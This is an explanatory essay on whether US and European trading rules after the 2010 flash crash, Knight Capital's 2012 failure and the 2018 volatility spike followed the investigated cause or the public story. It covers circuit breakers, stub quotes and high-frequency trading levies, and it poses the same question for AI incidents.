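# Did Rules Follow the Cause or the Public Story? Regulation after Automated Trading Failures, and Lessons for AI Incidents

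## Three trading failures and how market rules are made

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial products, setting the timing, price and size of each order without a person approving it. Automated trading quickly came to dominate the US share market. Between January 2005 and October 2009, the New York Stock Exchange went from handling 79.1% of the trading in its own listed shares to 25.1%, and the time it needed to fill a small order fell from about 10 seconds to 0.7 seconds. These figures come from the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US share markets.

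When automated trading fails in public, people start explaining the failure long before anyone has analyzed the data, and regulators may have to act before then. Did the rules that followed such failures address the actual cause or the public explanation? Three US cases are documented well enough to check, and the same question now comes up after AI incidents.

### The three failures

On 6 May 2010 share prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, found that about one share or fund in seven fell much further than the rest, some to a single cent. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly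 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348, according to *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010) by the law firm Kelley Drye. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said the breakdown in pricing lasted 20 minutes (SEC, *Panel 1 Transcript*, 2010). People soon called the episode the flash crash.

The Knight Capital failure occurred at a single trading firm, based in New Jersey. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, after a bungled software update, Knight's systems sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 for each one. The SEC (2013) found that Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. Outsiders saw the prices of more than 140 stocks jump about for no visible reason. A group of investors then saved the firm from bankruptcy, according to *Knight Capital reaches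 $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* in the trade publication Finextra.

On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 4%. The VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month, jumped 20 points. This was its largest one-day rise since the 1987 crash, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. Buying of VIX futures picked up at around 3:30 p.m. and peaked at 4:08, when contracts equal to about a quarter of the market changed hands in one minute. XIV, an exchange-traded product that let investors bet on calm markets, lost 84% of its value in a feedback loop of forced buying, and its issuer closed it.

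### How an order reaches the market

An investor who wants to trade on an exchange has to go through a broker, a firm that is a member of the exchange and trades for its customers. If the order is large, the broker's software usually splits it into many small ones and spreads them over time and across several trading venues. By 2010 there were many venues. No exchange had more than 19.4% of share volume in September 2009, and more than 200 brokers also filled orders in house. Small investors' orders often never reached an exchange. At eight retail brokers whose disclosures the SEC reviewed, nearly all customers' market orders went to dealers who could take the other side of the trade themselves. At an exchange, a computer called a matching engine paired buyers with sellers, and some exchanges responded in under a millisecond. Some brokers also let customers send orders through the broker's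 own exchange connection without checking the orders first.

Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of the bids and offers waiting for someone to trade with them. Most orders specify a price, but a market order is an instruction to buy or sell at the best price available, whatever that is. Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 500 shares when the book holds bids for 200 at $20.00 and 200 at $19.98, and the next bid down is one cent. The first 400 shares sell for about $20 each. The other 100 sell for one cent each, provided no other exchange is showing a better bid. If one is, federal rules don't allow the exchange to simply trade past it. Liquidity is the volume that can be bought or sold at once without moving the price much, and in this example it ran out after 400 shares.

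Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell the same share throughout the day and earn the difference between the two prices. They register with an exchange voluntarily, share by share, and must then keep both a bid and an offer posted. In May 2010, exchange rules generally let them choose the prices. A market maker that did not want to trade could therefore formally meet the obligation by posting a stub quote, a placeholder such as a one-cent bid that it never expected anyone to use.

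High-frequency trading (HFT) firms place and cancel orders in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Many act as market makers without taking on a market maker's duties. Exchanges sought their business by paying a rebate to the firm whose waiting order was filled and charging the other side up to 0.3 cents a share. The SEC wrote in 2010 that the term "high-frequency trading" had no settled definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) still described it as a broad term with no precise legal meaning, which makes it awkward to write a rule against "high-frequency traders" as such. The evidence on automated trading's effects is also mixed. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that it has improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some kinds of it may make periods of stress worse.

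Arbitrage spreads trouble from futures to shares. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell the same thing, or a close substitute, where it is expensive. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically, should move in line with the combined price of the 500 companies' shares. If heavy selling pushes the E-mini below the shares, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the shares, or a fund that holds them, until the gap closes. This carries the selling from the futures market into the stock market, and arbitrageurs' programs do it fast. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the disruption on 6 May 2010 spread to other venues "within minutes". The BIS described the same kind of trading at work in 2018.

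### Who writes the rules, and how long it takes

Shares and futures also have different regulators. The SEC regulates trading in shares and in options on them, and the CFTC regulates trading in futures, so a crash that spreads from one market to the other involves both agencies. The SEC oversees self-regulatory organizations, which write rules for their own members and file them with the SEC for approval. These organizations are the exchanges (26 on the SEC's list in April 2026) and FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices brokers.

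The SEC usually writes its own rules in up to three steps, which it set out in a bulletin for investors (SEC, 2015). If the subject is unusually complicated, the agency may first publish a concept release, which describes a problem and asks the public questions about it. It then publishes a proposal, normally with the text of the rule, and typically allows 30 to 60 days for comment. The proposal also includes an analysis of the rule's economic effects, as a later SEC bulletin explains. The commission may then adopt a final version, together with a document that takes account of the comments. The release on market structure was a concept release. The SEC published it in January 2010, asked about high-frequency trading among many other topics, and closed the comment period on 21 April, fifteen days before the flash crash.

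The SEC has a deadline for acting on rule changes that exchanges file, but no general deadline for acting on its own proposals. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, as Congress amended it in July 2010, the SEC has 45 days after publishing a filing to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings. Extensions and proceedings can lengthen this to at most 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on the day the exchange files them. The SEC also has less discretion over filings than over its own rules, because it must approve any filing that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have written a different rule.

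Two rules from the spring of 2010 show how much the routes can differ. After the crash, Schapiro called in the heads of the exchanges and FINRA, who then filed rules for circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far too fast. Any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading everywhere for five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved the rules for a trial period on 10 June, five weeks after the crash, and expected the pauses to start as early as the next day. The exchanges had filed at the SEC's behest, according to the law firm White & Case in *SEC Approves Stock by Stock Circuit Breakers*, so their filing does not show that the rules were their idea.

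The consolidated audit trail, a single database of US share and option orders that regulators can use to reconstruct trading, took fourteen years from proposal to full operation. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, while the exchanges' circuit breakers were out for comment, and adopted the rule in July 2012. But the rule only required the exchanges and FINRA to draw up a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They reported the system fully in place in July 2024. By April 2026 the SEC was asking the public whether to change it, in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

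The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the preliminary findings by CFTC and SEC staff to 18 May 2010, their full report to 30 September, and an advisory committee's recommendations to February 2011. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, later said that the May document contained facts but "no real explanations". The June circuit breakers were therefore introduced before there was an official explanation of why prices had moved as they did.

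### Technical cause and public story

The SEC Historical Society, in *Reevaluating the National Market System*, says people blamed high-frequency trading, the spread of trading across many venues, and a "fat finger", meaning a clerk who typed the wrong number. By 18 May, CFTC and SEC staff had found no evidence of a fat finger or hacking, but they could not yet rule out either.

The technical cause of a failure is the chain of events in systems and orders that produced it, as reconstructed from data. The public story is the dominant account, in press coverage and political speech, of what went wrong and who or what was to blame. It can be correct, partly correct or wrong, and it can change when an official report comes out.

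To find out which of the two a rule followed, it helps to put the same four questions to every rule:

1. When did someone first propose it?
2. Which link in the technical cause, or which part of the public story, does it act on?
3. Would it have prevented the event or made it smaller?
4. What reason does its own text give?

An invented case shows how a rule can match the cause of a failure, the public story about it, both, or neither. A fund is selling shares by computer when the data feed that supplies its prices freezes at $50. The program keeps selling as though the price were still $50, and within four minutes the real price is $30. Newspapers and several senators blame high-speed traders. A rule that selling programs must shut down when their price data is more than a second old matches the cause. A fee on cancelled orders matches the story, because high-speed traders cancel orders constantly,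 but it would have done nothing about the frozen feed. A rule that all automated trading firms, including high-speed traders, must test their programs against bad data matches both. A rule that brokers must print their charges in larger type matches neither, even if politicians cite the crash when promoting it.

The date a rule was first proposed can overturn a seemingly secure conclusion about why it was made. If an exchange had proposed the cancellation fee two years earlier to relieve its crowded data lines, then newspaper coverage did not give rise to the rule, although it may have got it passed. The reason stated in a rule's text also needs careful reading, since officials can add a paragraph about a recent crash to a rule they drafted for other purposes.

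Circuit breakers are harder to classify. A pause after a 10% fall would have stopped the invented crash at about $45, so it does well on the third question. But it responds to the falling price, the last step in the chain of events, and would do the same if a mistyped order or a panic had caused the fall. Because a circuit breaker fits nearly every possible cause, adopting one is poor evidence that the rule-makers had identified the actual cause.

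There are four competing views of the actual record. The first is that regulators responded to the public story and aimed their rules at the culprits whom the press and politicians had named. The second is that the rules addressed each link in the chain of causes that investigators found. The third is that the incidents mostly prompted officials to issue rules they were already preparing. The fourth is that nobody can yet say whether the rules matched the cause, because the official cause is itself disputed, especially for 2010, where researchers disagree about how much of the incident one large automated sale of E-mini contracts explains.

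## The view that regulators answered the public story

On this view, officials wrote rules against high-frequency trading because the press and politicians had blamed it for the flash crash. If so, we should find that the press and politicians blamed high-frequency traders before anyone had evidence against them, and that some of the rules targeted those traders in ways that would have done little to stop the crash. We find both, although the rules that fit the view best are mostly European.

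### From a typing error to fast computers

The first explanation to spread was a typing error. On 6 May 2010 the business channel CNBC reported that a trader had entered "B" for billion instead of "M" for million in a deal that may have involved the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, according to InvestmentNews' *Trading error may have been real source of sell-off*. The report was plausible because Procter & Gamble's shares had fallen by as much as 37% that afternoon. CNBC said the order had gone through Citigroup, but included many disclaimers in its story, according to VentureBeat's *Stock market snafu*. Citigroup said it had no evidence that it had made such a mistake.

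The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big drop* (2010) described an error in the futures market, rather than in one company's shares, as one possibility under investigation. Someone who meant to sell $16 million of futures might have ordered the sale of $16 billion. By 8 May, US regulators were discounting the whole input-error theory, according to an update to iTnews' *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses*.

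Hackers were the other early suspects. On Sunday 9 May, John Brennan, the White House counterterrorism adviser, said on television that officials had found no link between a cyber attack and the crash, according to an Associated Press report that CircleID (2010) quoted. *The Machines That Ate the Market*, an article that the Infowarrior mailing list circulated that month, describes a hedge fund manager named Woods who first thought that extremists had broken into the network that carries automated trades. When no reports of terrorism appeared, he began to suspect the speed of the market itself.

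Others blamed computers within a day of the crash. In *High-Speed Trading Glitch Costs Investors Billions*, Schwartz and Story (2010) wrote in The New York Times that the glitch was "years in the making" and that the rise of computers had driven it. They put high-frequency trading at 50 to 75% of daily volume and called the day's volatility unexplained.

Cendrowski, Kimes and Kowitt (2010) wrote in *FAQ*, a running explainer for Fortune, that "no one really knows yet" how the plunge started. One fund manager told them that a sudden spike in selling probably came from high-frequency trading. Manoj Narang, who ran the high-frequency firm Tradeworx, thought the trouble had begun in S&P futures and spread to individual shares as trading programs brought their prices into line. He also predicted that high-frequency traders would get the blame "no matter what happens", and found it amusing that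 people were now blaming them for stopping trading. Narang was defending his own business, but his guess about futures was close to what the official report described in September.

The story reached Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash, when Schapiro and Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chair, told a House subcommittee that they did not yet know what had gone wrong. Representative Brad Sherman asked Schapiro how far she agreed that high-frequency traders were "just parasites on the market". The Christian Science Monitor's *Days later, mystery still shrouds stock market's 'flash crash'* reported the question and noted that nobody had yet implicated high-frequency trading as a cause. Hall (2010), in *Stock market plunge still a mystery*, covered the same hearing and wrote that high-frequency trading "is thought to have turned a downturn into a near-collapse", without saying who thought so.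 Sherman proposed a small tax on high-frequency trading, but Gensler described evidence that pointed to someone else, a single trader who had accounted for about 9% of E-mini trading while the market fell and had kept selling as it recovered.

### Why the explanation lasted

Polls from that summer suggest that people who handled other people's money had largely accepted the explanation. Market Strategies International surveyed US retail financial advisers between 23 and 29 June 2010, and over 80% named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors to the day's volatility, according to *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of E-mini trading by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010, revised 2014). The consultancy TABB found that 62% of the institutional investors it surveyed after the crash viewed high-frequency trading negatively, Investment Executive reported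 in *Confidence in U.S. equity market structure highly polarized since May 6 crash*. Brokers and trading venues, which earn money from trading volume, still viewed it favorably.

The 80% figure presumably counts every adviser who named either computers or high-frequency trading among several contributors. If so, far fewer than 80% singled out high-frequency traders. *Over-reliance on computers 'caused Flash Crash'* (Swabey, 2010) reports that a quarter of advisers blamed over-reliance on computers, 19% called high-frequency trading a primary cause and one in ten blamed a technical glitch. The survey's sponsor also had a stake in the answer. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock Survey* (2010) says that BlackRock's iShares business commissioned it, and iShares sells exchange-traded funds, a type of product that fell especially hard on 6 May. The poll also cannot have prompted the first new rule, circuit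 breakers for single shares, because the SEC approved it two weeks before the advisers endorsed it.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a misfortune becomes a political problem only when people come to see it as somebody's doing rather than fate. Advocates therefore compete to establish a causal story, an account of who or what caused the harm, and so of who should stop it or pay for it.

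*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists Stone's four types of cause. An accidental cause is bad luck, such as a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. A cause is intentional when a person or group knowingly did harm, and inadvertent when people acted on purpose but did not foresee the damage. It is mechanical when a device, or a person behaving like one, carried out instructions without anyone exercising judgment.

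The explanations of May 2010 fit these types fairly well, and each implied a different remedy. A mistyped order would be an inadvertent cause, and the remedy would be better checks at one broker. Hacking would be an intentional cause and a matter for the police. Algorithms that set one another off would be a mechanical cause, and the remedy would be controls on the machines. Sherman's remark about parasites turned the mechanical story into an intentional one, with a culprit who profited from the harm and whom Congress could tax. In Stone's terms, that is the most useful kind of story for anyone who wants a law. However, her theory is about how stories gain political force, which they can do whether or not they are true.

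*No-Brainer*, by Genova, examines why the flash crash in particular had such force, drawing on the congressional hearings, the regulators' reports and the media coverage. Genova argues that a fat finger or a terrorist attack was a more comforting idea than algorithms sending one another runaway price signals. The public accounts framed the crash as a crisis in automation, which implied that human judgment could have prevented it, even though firms had automated their trading to get rid of human error. Genova adds that the New York Stock Exchange, which still had people on its floor, came out looking better than its younger electronic rivals.

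In Fortune's explainer, for example, a spokesperson for the New York exchange said that its market makers had kept Procter & Gamble's share price above $56 there, while it dropped to almost $39 on Nasdaq. The New York exchange had been losing business to electronic rivals, so it had a commercial reason to tell the story that way.

Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, asks why the 2010 flash crash became the standard example in debates about fast trading. He questions the impact that people usually attribute to it and suggests that it draws so much attention because it evokes familiar fears of technology and herd behavior. The crash still serves as a warning in IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (June 2025), which retells the events of that day with AI as the new worry. Finding out whether such fears also changed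 the law requires examining the rules themselves.

### The rules that fit the view best

Kirilenko and colleagues write that "in response to public pressure", governments and exchanges around the world came up with "a variety of anti-HFT measures", from transaction taxes to limits on how many messages a trader may send. Using the CFTC's records of who traded what, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but did make it worse. Those records can't show why any government acted, though. The remark about public pressure comes in their introduction, where they cite a newspaper article to support the list of measures.

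The rules that best support the view are the French and Italian levies on cancelled orders, Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, the provisions on algorithms in MiFID II (the EU's main law on financial markets), and Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed and later withdrew. The table applies the four questions to each rule.

| Rule | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the 2010 crash | Stated reason |
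|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and Italian levies | 2012 | Orders that a trader cancels or changes within half a second | Little or none | Revenue, as part of wider taxes on financial transactions |
| German High-Frequency Trading Act | July 2012 | Fast traders' licenses and order numbers; controls on trading algorithms; trading pauses | Some, through the controls and pauses | Speed and complexity of algorithmic trading; load on exchange systems |
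| MiFID II, algorithm provisions | December 2010, in a consultation | Limits and tests for algorithms; exchange capacity; trading pauses | Some, through the limits and pauses | Weaknesses that the 2008 crisis exposed; risks of new trading technology |
| Regulation AT | November 2015 | Risk controls, testing and registration in automated futures trading | Uncertain | The move from trading floors to automated trading |

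France's parliament passed its levy in March 2012, and it took effect on 1 August, the day of the Knight Capital failure. A firm that traded at high frequency from France owed 0.01% of the value of orders it cancelled or changed within half a second, once these made up more than 80% of its orders in a day. Market making was exempt. Many firms that traded French shares at high speed worked from London, where the levy did not apply. Italy adopted a similar levy in its budget law of December 2012, with a rate of 0.02% and a threshold of 60%, and applied it to foreign firms too.

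These levies resemble the cancellation fee in the invented example of the frozen data feed, and they fail to address the cause of the real crash for much the same reason. According to the official report, an automated program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in 13 minutes. The damage that Kirilenko and colleagues attribute to high-frequency traders also came from trades. These traders took the last contracts available at the best price before slower traders could, which moved the price to the next level sooner. A trader whose orders go through pays nothing under a levy on cancelled orders. The economists opposed taxes and fees in general, because high-frequency firms would pass the cost on to other investors, and recommended short trading pauses instead.

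Germany is the most revealing case because its government had stated its doubts publicly. In 2011, opposition Social Democrats (SPD) submitted written questions in which they called the flash crash a *Sinnbild*, an emblem, of crashes linked to computer trading. The government replied in *Gefahren und Regulierungsmöglichkeiten des computergestützten Hochfrequenzhandels* (Bundesregierung, 2011) that nobody had yet conclusively shown that high-frequency trading contributed to price turbulence, and that the flash crash had more to do with the particular structure of US markets. It still welcomed stricter regulation because it saw potential risks in high-frequency trading.

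Germany's finance ministry published a draft on 30 July 2012, according to JD Supra's *German High Frequency Trading Act*. Knight Capital's failure came two days later, so it cannot have inspired the draft. When the coalition was about to settle the text, City A.M.'s *German government to agree a law on high-speed trading* described the government as "keen to avoid similar crashes" on German exchanges. The Act came into force on 15 May 2013, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported in *Germany Adopts New Prudential Rules for High-Frequency Trading* (2013).

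The Act's requirements are less closely tied to the public story than its name suggests. Ortkemper (2012), in *New rules for high-frequency trading*, reviewed the draft for BaFin, the German financial regulator. Several provisions do concern high-frequency traders or the large number of orders they send. Traders who had not needed a license now had to get one, exchanges had to charge extra for excessive use of their systems, and members had to keep a reasonable ratio between orders entered and trades made. BaFin's initial test for a high-frequency trader included an average of 75,000 messages per trading day, according to a Cleary Gottlieb memorandum. A slow, steady seller like the one in 2010 could send far fewer messages than that.

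Other provisions come closer to the cause and apply to anyone who trades by algorithm. Investment firms and fund managers must set limits on their trading systems and make sure the systems do not contribute to a disorderly market. The official report in 2010 described the big seller as a mutual fund group whose program took no account of price. These duties would have applied to a German fund manager with such a program, but the manager's limits might still have been too loose.

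The Act also requires exchanges to have safeguards against violent price moves, such as short trading pauses. This provision fits the crash best, since the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause. But Ortkemper notes that some German exchanges already had such measures, so here the Act mostly wrote existing practice into law.

The politics around the bill also fit the view. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2013, the invited expert Dirk Müller said he would ban high-frequency trading completely (Bundestag, *Auszug aus Wortprotokoll der öffentlichen Anhörung*, 2013). The SPD invoked the flash crash and complained that the Act did not force traders to leave their orders in place for a minimum time (SPD-Fraktion, *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD*, 2013). The Free Democrats, the junior party in the coalition, claimed that the law had been their initiative (FDP-Fraktion,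 *SÄNGER*, 2013), though the weekly Jungle World described them as having long resisted regulation. If they had, they presumably claimed credit because they thought the law was popular.

MiFID II went through a similar process on a larger scale. In October 2012 the European Parliament voted that every order should stay valid for at least 500 milliseconds, as the SPD's motion records. The rule would have directly affected high-frequency traders, whose business depends on withdrawing orders quickly. Negotiators dropped it, and the directive that the EU adopted in May 2014 instead requires firms to test their algorithms, set limits on them and tell regulators that they use them. It also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading. The European Commission's *Delegierte Verordnung (EU) .../... der Kommission* (2016) set out the exchanges' duties in detail, including checks on members, capacity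 requirements and ways of handling volatility.

These rules have applied since January 2018. Member states had until 29 September 2025 to implement an amendment that kept the duties on algorithms and made the provisions on trading halts more detailed. In Germany, BaFin still cites the 2013 Act on its page about algorithmic trading.

Regulation AT fits the view least well of the four. The CFTC proposed it in November 2015, five and a half years after the crash, which was long enough for the early anger to fade. The proposal would have required automated traders, their brokers and the futures exchanges each to apply risk controls to orders, and more trading firms to register. It would also have required firms to keep their algorithms' source code where the CFTC could inspect it without a subpoena, and firms objected strongly. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and that December adopted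 three short principles instead, which direct exchanges to apply risk controls and report serious disruptions. Even the original version might not have helped in 2010. A cap on the pace of orders catches a program that has run out of control, but the big seller's program was following its instructions to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

### European laws after an American crash

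If the German government was right that American market structures caused the crash, it is odd that a German law followed. The simplest explanation is that the crash mattered in Europe as an example. In a 2018 question reproduced in Bundesregierung's *Hochfrequenzhandel in Deutschland* (2018), Green members of the Bundestag wrote that legislators and regulators worldwide had turned their attention to high-frequency trading after May 2010. In its 2011 questions, the SPD also cited Christine Lagarde, then France's economy minister, as wanting a partial ban by the end of 2010. No European market had suffered a comparable crash by then.

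There are less dramatic explanations. The same kinds of program traded in Frankfurt and Paris, so a government could reasonably check its own markets after a failure in another country. The SPD's deputies could also point to Deutsche Bank, where a computer fault in June 2010 placed mistaken sell orders worth about €150 billion on a Japanese exchange. The exchange reprimanded the bank for not controlling its algorithm properly. That episode would justify requiring limits and tests even if the flash crash had never happened, but it would not justify a levy on cancelled orders.

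Timing also mattered, because the European Commission was already revising MiFID when the crash became famous and needed only to add articles to it. In December 2010, the Commission consulted on tighter rules for high-frequency trading. The crash probably helps explain why algorithms got their own articles, but it explains little of what those articles say, because most of them describe precautions that any engineer might recommend for a fast automated system.

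### Other motives, and proposals that failed

Officials gave several reasons for these rules that were unrelated to the flash crash. European securities supervisors had asked the industry about high-frequency trading in April 2010, a month before the crash. Ortkemper mentions the strain that huge numbers of orders put on exchange computers, and manipulative practices such as quote stuffing, in which a trader floods the market with orders to slow competitors down. The German government's bill to bring MiFID II into national law traces the EU's reforms to the financial crisis that began in 2008 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Novellierung von Finanzmarktvorschriften auf Grund europäischer Rechtsakte*, 2017).

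Strain on exchange computers is a good reason to charge for cancelled orders, and would have been even without a crash. The 2008 crisis explains much less. It accounts for the directive as a whole, but it began in mortgage lending and gives no reason to test trading algorithms. France's levy was part of a tax meant to make the financial sector contribute to public funds, so revenue was a real motive, but a levy that fell only on cancelled orders and exempted market making was never going to raise much.

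A regulator may also answer a public story deliberately. *High-Frequency Trading* (Korsmo, 2014), a law review article, finds the evidence that high-frequency trading causes extreme volatility "surprisingly mixed" and says that fear of it nevertheless produced "a welter of proposed reforms". But Korsmo counts reassuring small investors among the purposes of regulation, because they may leave the market if they believe that machines have made it unsafe. Schapiro reasoned similarly in a speech reported in InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders* (2010), where she pointed out that investors had withdrawn money from share funds every week since 6 May. Regulators can adopt a rule for this reason, and so follow the public story, without being mistaken about the cause.

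The US record is the most serious problem for this view. High-frequency traders were at least as unpopular there as in Europe, and officials considered many measures against them. In the same speech, Schapiro said the SEC would consider requiring such firms to keep buying and selling in bad times and requiring quotes to last for a minimum period. The SEC imposed neither requirement. Sherman's tax did not pass. On high-frequency trading, the Dodd-Frank Act, the large financial reform that Congress completed ten weeks after the crash, only ordered a study, according to Korsmo. A later House bill, which never became law, would have made the CFTC define high-frequency trading and register the firms that do it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2014 Mary Jo White, a later SEC chair, promised to make unregistered high-frequency firms register, but the SEC did not finish a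 rule bringing more of them under FINRA's supervision until August 2023.

Defenders of the view can answer that failed proposals still show what officials were responding to. InvestmentNews' *Institutional traders down on high-frequency traders* reported that the SEC was considering standards for high-frequency traders to prevent another flash crash, even though regulators had not blamed the crash on them. But the claim is about rules, and in the United States the public story influenced what officials proposed much more than what they adopted.

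## The view that rules answered what investigators found

Between 2010 and 2012, US exchanges and the SEC introduced five sets of rules to address how share prices had behaved in the flash crash, and none singled out high-frequency traders. The rules paused trading in shares whose prices had collapsed, banned one-cent placeholder bids and set out in advance which trades the exchanges would cancel. On this view, officials set the rumors aside, examined the trading records and fixed the faults they found.

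The best early evidence is *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), the written statement for the House hearing on 11 May. In it, Schapiro went through the press reports one at a time. She had no evidence of a mistyped order, hackers or terrorists, and trading in Procter & Gamble had not been unusual enough beforehand to set off the wider fall. Shares had followed the E-mini down, but arbitrage makes them do that every day, so the sequence did not show what had started the selling. On high-frequency traders, she said it was "too early to know" whether short-term professional strategies had played any role. She also reminded Congress that US share prices fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, when one exchange with human traders dominated the market.

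Schapiro then asked why some shares had fallen so much further than the rest. The trading records could help answer that even if nobody knew what had started the selling. She described four faults, and considered the most significant to be that some professional buyers had stopped bidding.

The exchanges had also reacted to the fall in different ways. When a share dropped quickly, the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading to give its market makers time to look for buyers. Other venues kept trading and could ignore New York's price. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third because they thought its systems were failing, though the third exchange denied that they were.

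The other two faults were in the orders themselves. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at the market price if a share falls to a chosen level. With few buyers left, some of those orders were filled at stub quotes. One share opened and closed above $40 but traded at a penny in between.

### A rule for each fault

The table puts the four questions to the five sets of rules.

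| Rule | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the 2010 crash | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | May 2010 | A 10% move in one share within five minutes; exchanges that paused at different times | Fewer extreme prices in the shares covered | Differing rules across exchanges |
| Standards for cancelling trades | May 2010, in outline | Uncertainty about which trades would stand | Little on prices; clearer treatment afterwards | The 60% cut-off chosen after the event |
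| Stub-quote ban | September 2010 | Market makers' placeholder bids and offers | Few or no one-cent trades against market makers | Stub quotes' large part in the cancelled trades |
| Limit up-limit down | April 2011 | Trades far from a share's recent average price | Almost no trades at absurd prices | Mistaken trades that set off the first breakers |
| Revised market-wide breakers | September 2011 | A 7%, 13% or 20% fall in the S&P 500 | Probably a 15-minute halt | Old breakers that never triggered on 6 May |

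The first circuit breakers addressed the complaint that exchanges had acted separately. When the SEC (2010) announced the proposal on 18 May, it noted that about 30 S&P 500 stocks had fallen at least 10% within five minutes on the day of the crash. Schapiro said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse. A pause on all exchanges at once would stop sellers from moving to one that was still open. But the first version covered only S&P 500 stocks and left out exchange-traded funds, which the crash had affected most.

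In September, the SEC (2010) extended the circuit breakers to more shares and some of those funds, and on the same day approved standards for cancelling trades. After the close on 6 May, the exchanges had agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Schapiro (2010) reported in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that this decision undid more than 20,000 trades in 326 shares and funds. A buyer who paid 59% below the earlier price kept the bargain that a buyer at 61% below lost. Schapiro had pointed out in May that the cancellations hurt the people who had been willing to buy while everyone else was selling. Such buyers have one more reason to stay away next time if they can't tell whether their trades will stand.

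The new standards set the cut-offs for cancelling trades in advance. After a single-stock pause, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from the price that triggered the pause for stocks priced at $25 or less, 5% for those priced up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. In a disruption that hit more than 20 stocks without circuit breakers, the cut-off was 30%.

The stub-quote ban is the best match between a fault and a rule. The SEC (2010) announced that from 6 December 2010, market makers would have to keep their bids and offers within 8% of the best price in any share that had a circuit breaker, or within 20% near the open and close. In other shares the limit was 30%. One exchange, NYSE Arca, had offered market makers a ready-made order that bid one cent and asked for twice the previous day's closing price. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes*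 (2010) records that the exchange had to withdraw this order type. The SEC received no comments on the ban, so it is hard to see it as a concession to public pressure.

Experience with the first breakers led to limit up-limit down. They could act only after a trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy share. The SEC (2011) gave this as the reason for replacing them when the exchanges filed the new plan in April 2011. A few of the 26 commenters on the first breakers had already suggested a price limit like those in futures markets, according to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*.

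The old market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading during the crash. They were based on the Dow, which was down 9.16% at its lowest on 6 May, just short of the first trigger at 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because after 2:30 p.m. the Dow had to fall 20%. In February 2011, the two agencies' joint advisory committee recommended a review of these breakers, as the SEC noted when it published the exchanges' proposal that September.

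Under the revised rules, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The SEC (2012) approved the rules on a trial basis, and they took effect in 2013. Since the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow on 6 May, the 7% trigger would probably have halted trading between 2:42 and 2:47 p.m. The halt would have come too late to prevent most of the fall in the index, but in time to prevent many of the worst trades in single shares.

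### How a price band stops a one-cent trade

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at about $40 for the past five minutes. An investor has a stop-loss order to sell 500 shares if the price falls to $39. A burst of selling takes the price down to $39, and the order becomes a market order. By then most market makers have left, and the only remaining bids are for 100 shares at $38.95, 100 at $38.60, and a stub quote at one cent. The investor gets $7,755 for the first 200 shares and $3 for the other 300. At $39 each, all 500 would have brought in $19,500.

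Limit up-limit down blocks the last part of that sale. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two SEC economists, describes the procedure. The central systems that combine quotes from all the exchanges also calculate a reference price for each share, the average price of its trades over the preceding five minutes. They update the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%. For shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, trades may occur up to 5% above or below the reference price. For most other shares the band is 10%. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider bands, and under the original plan all bands doubled near the open and close.

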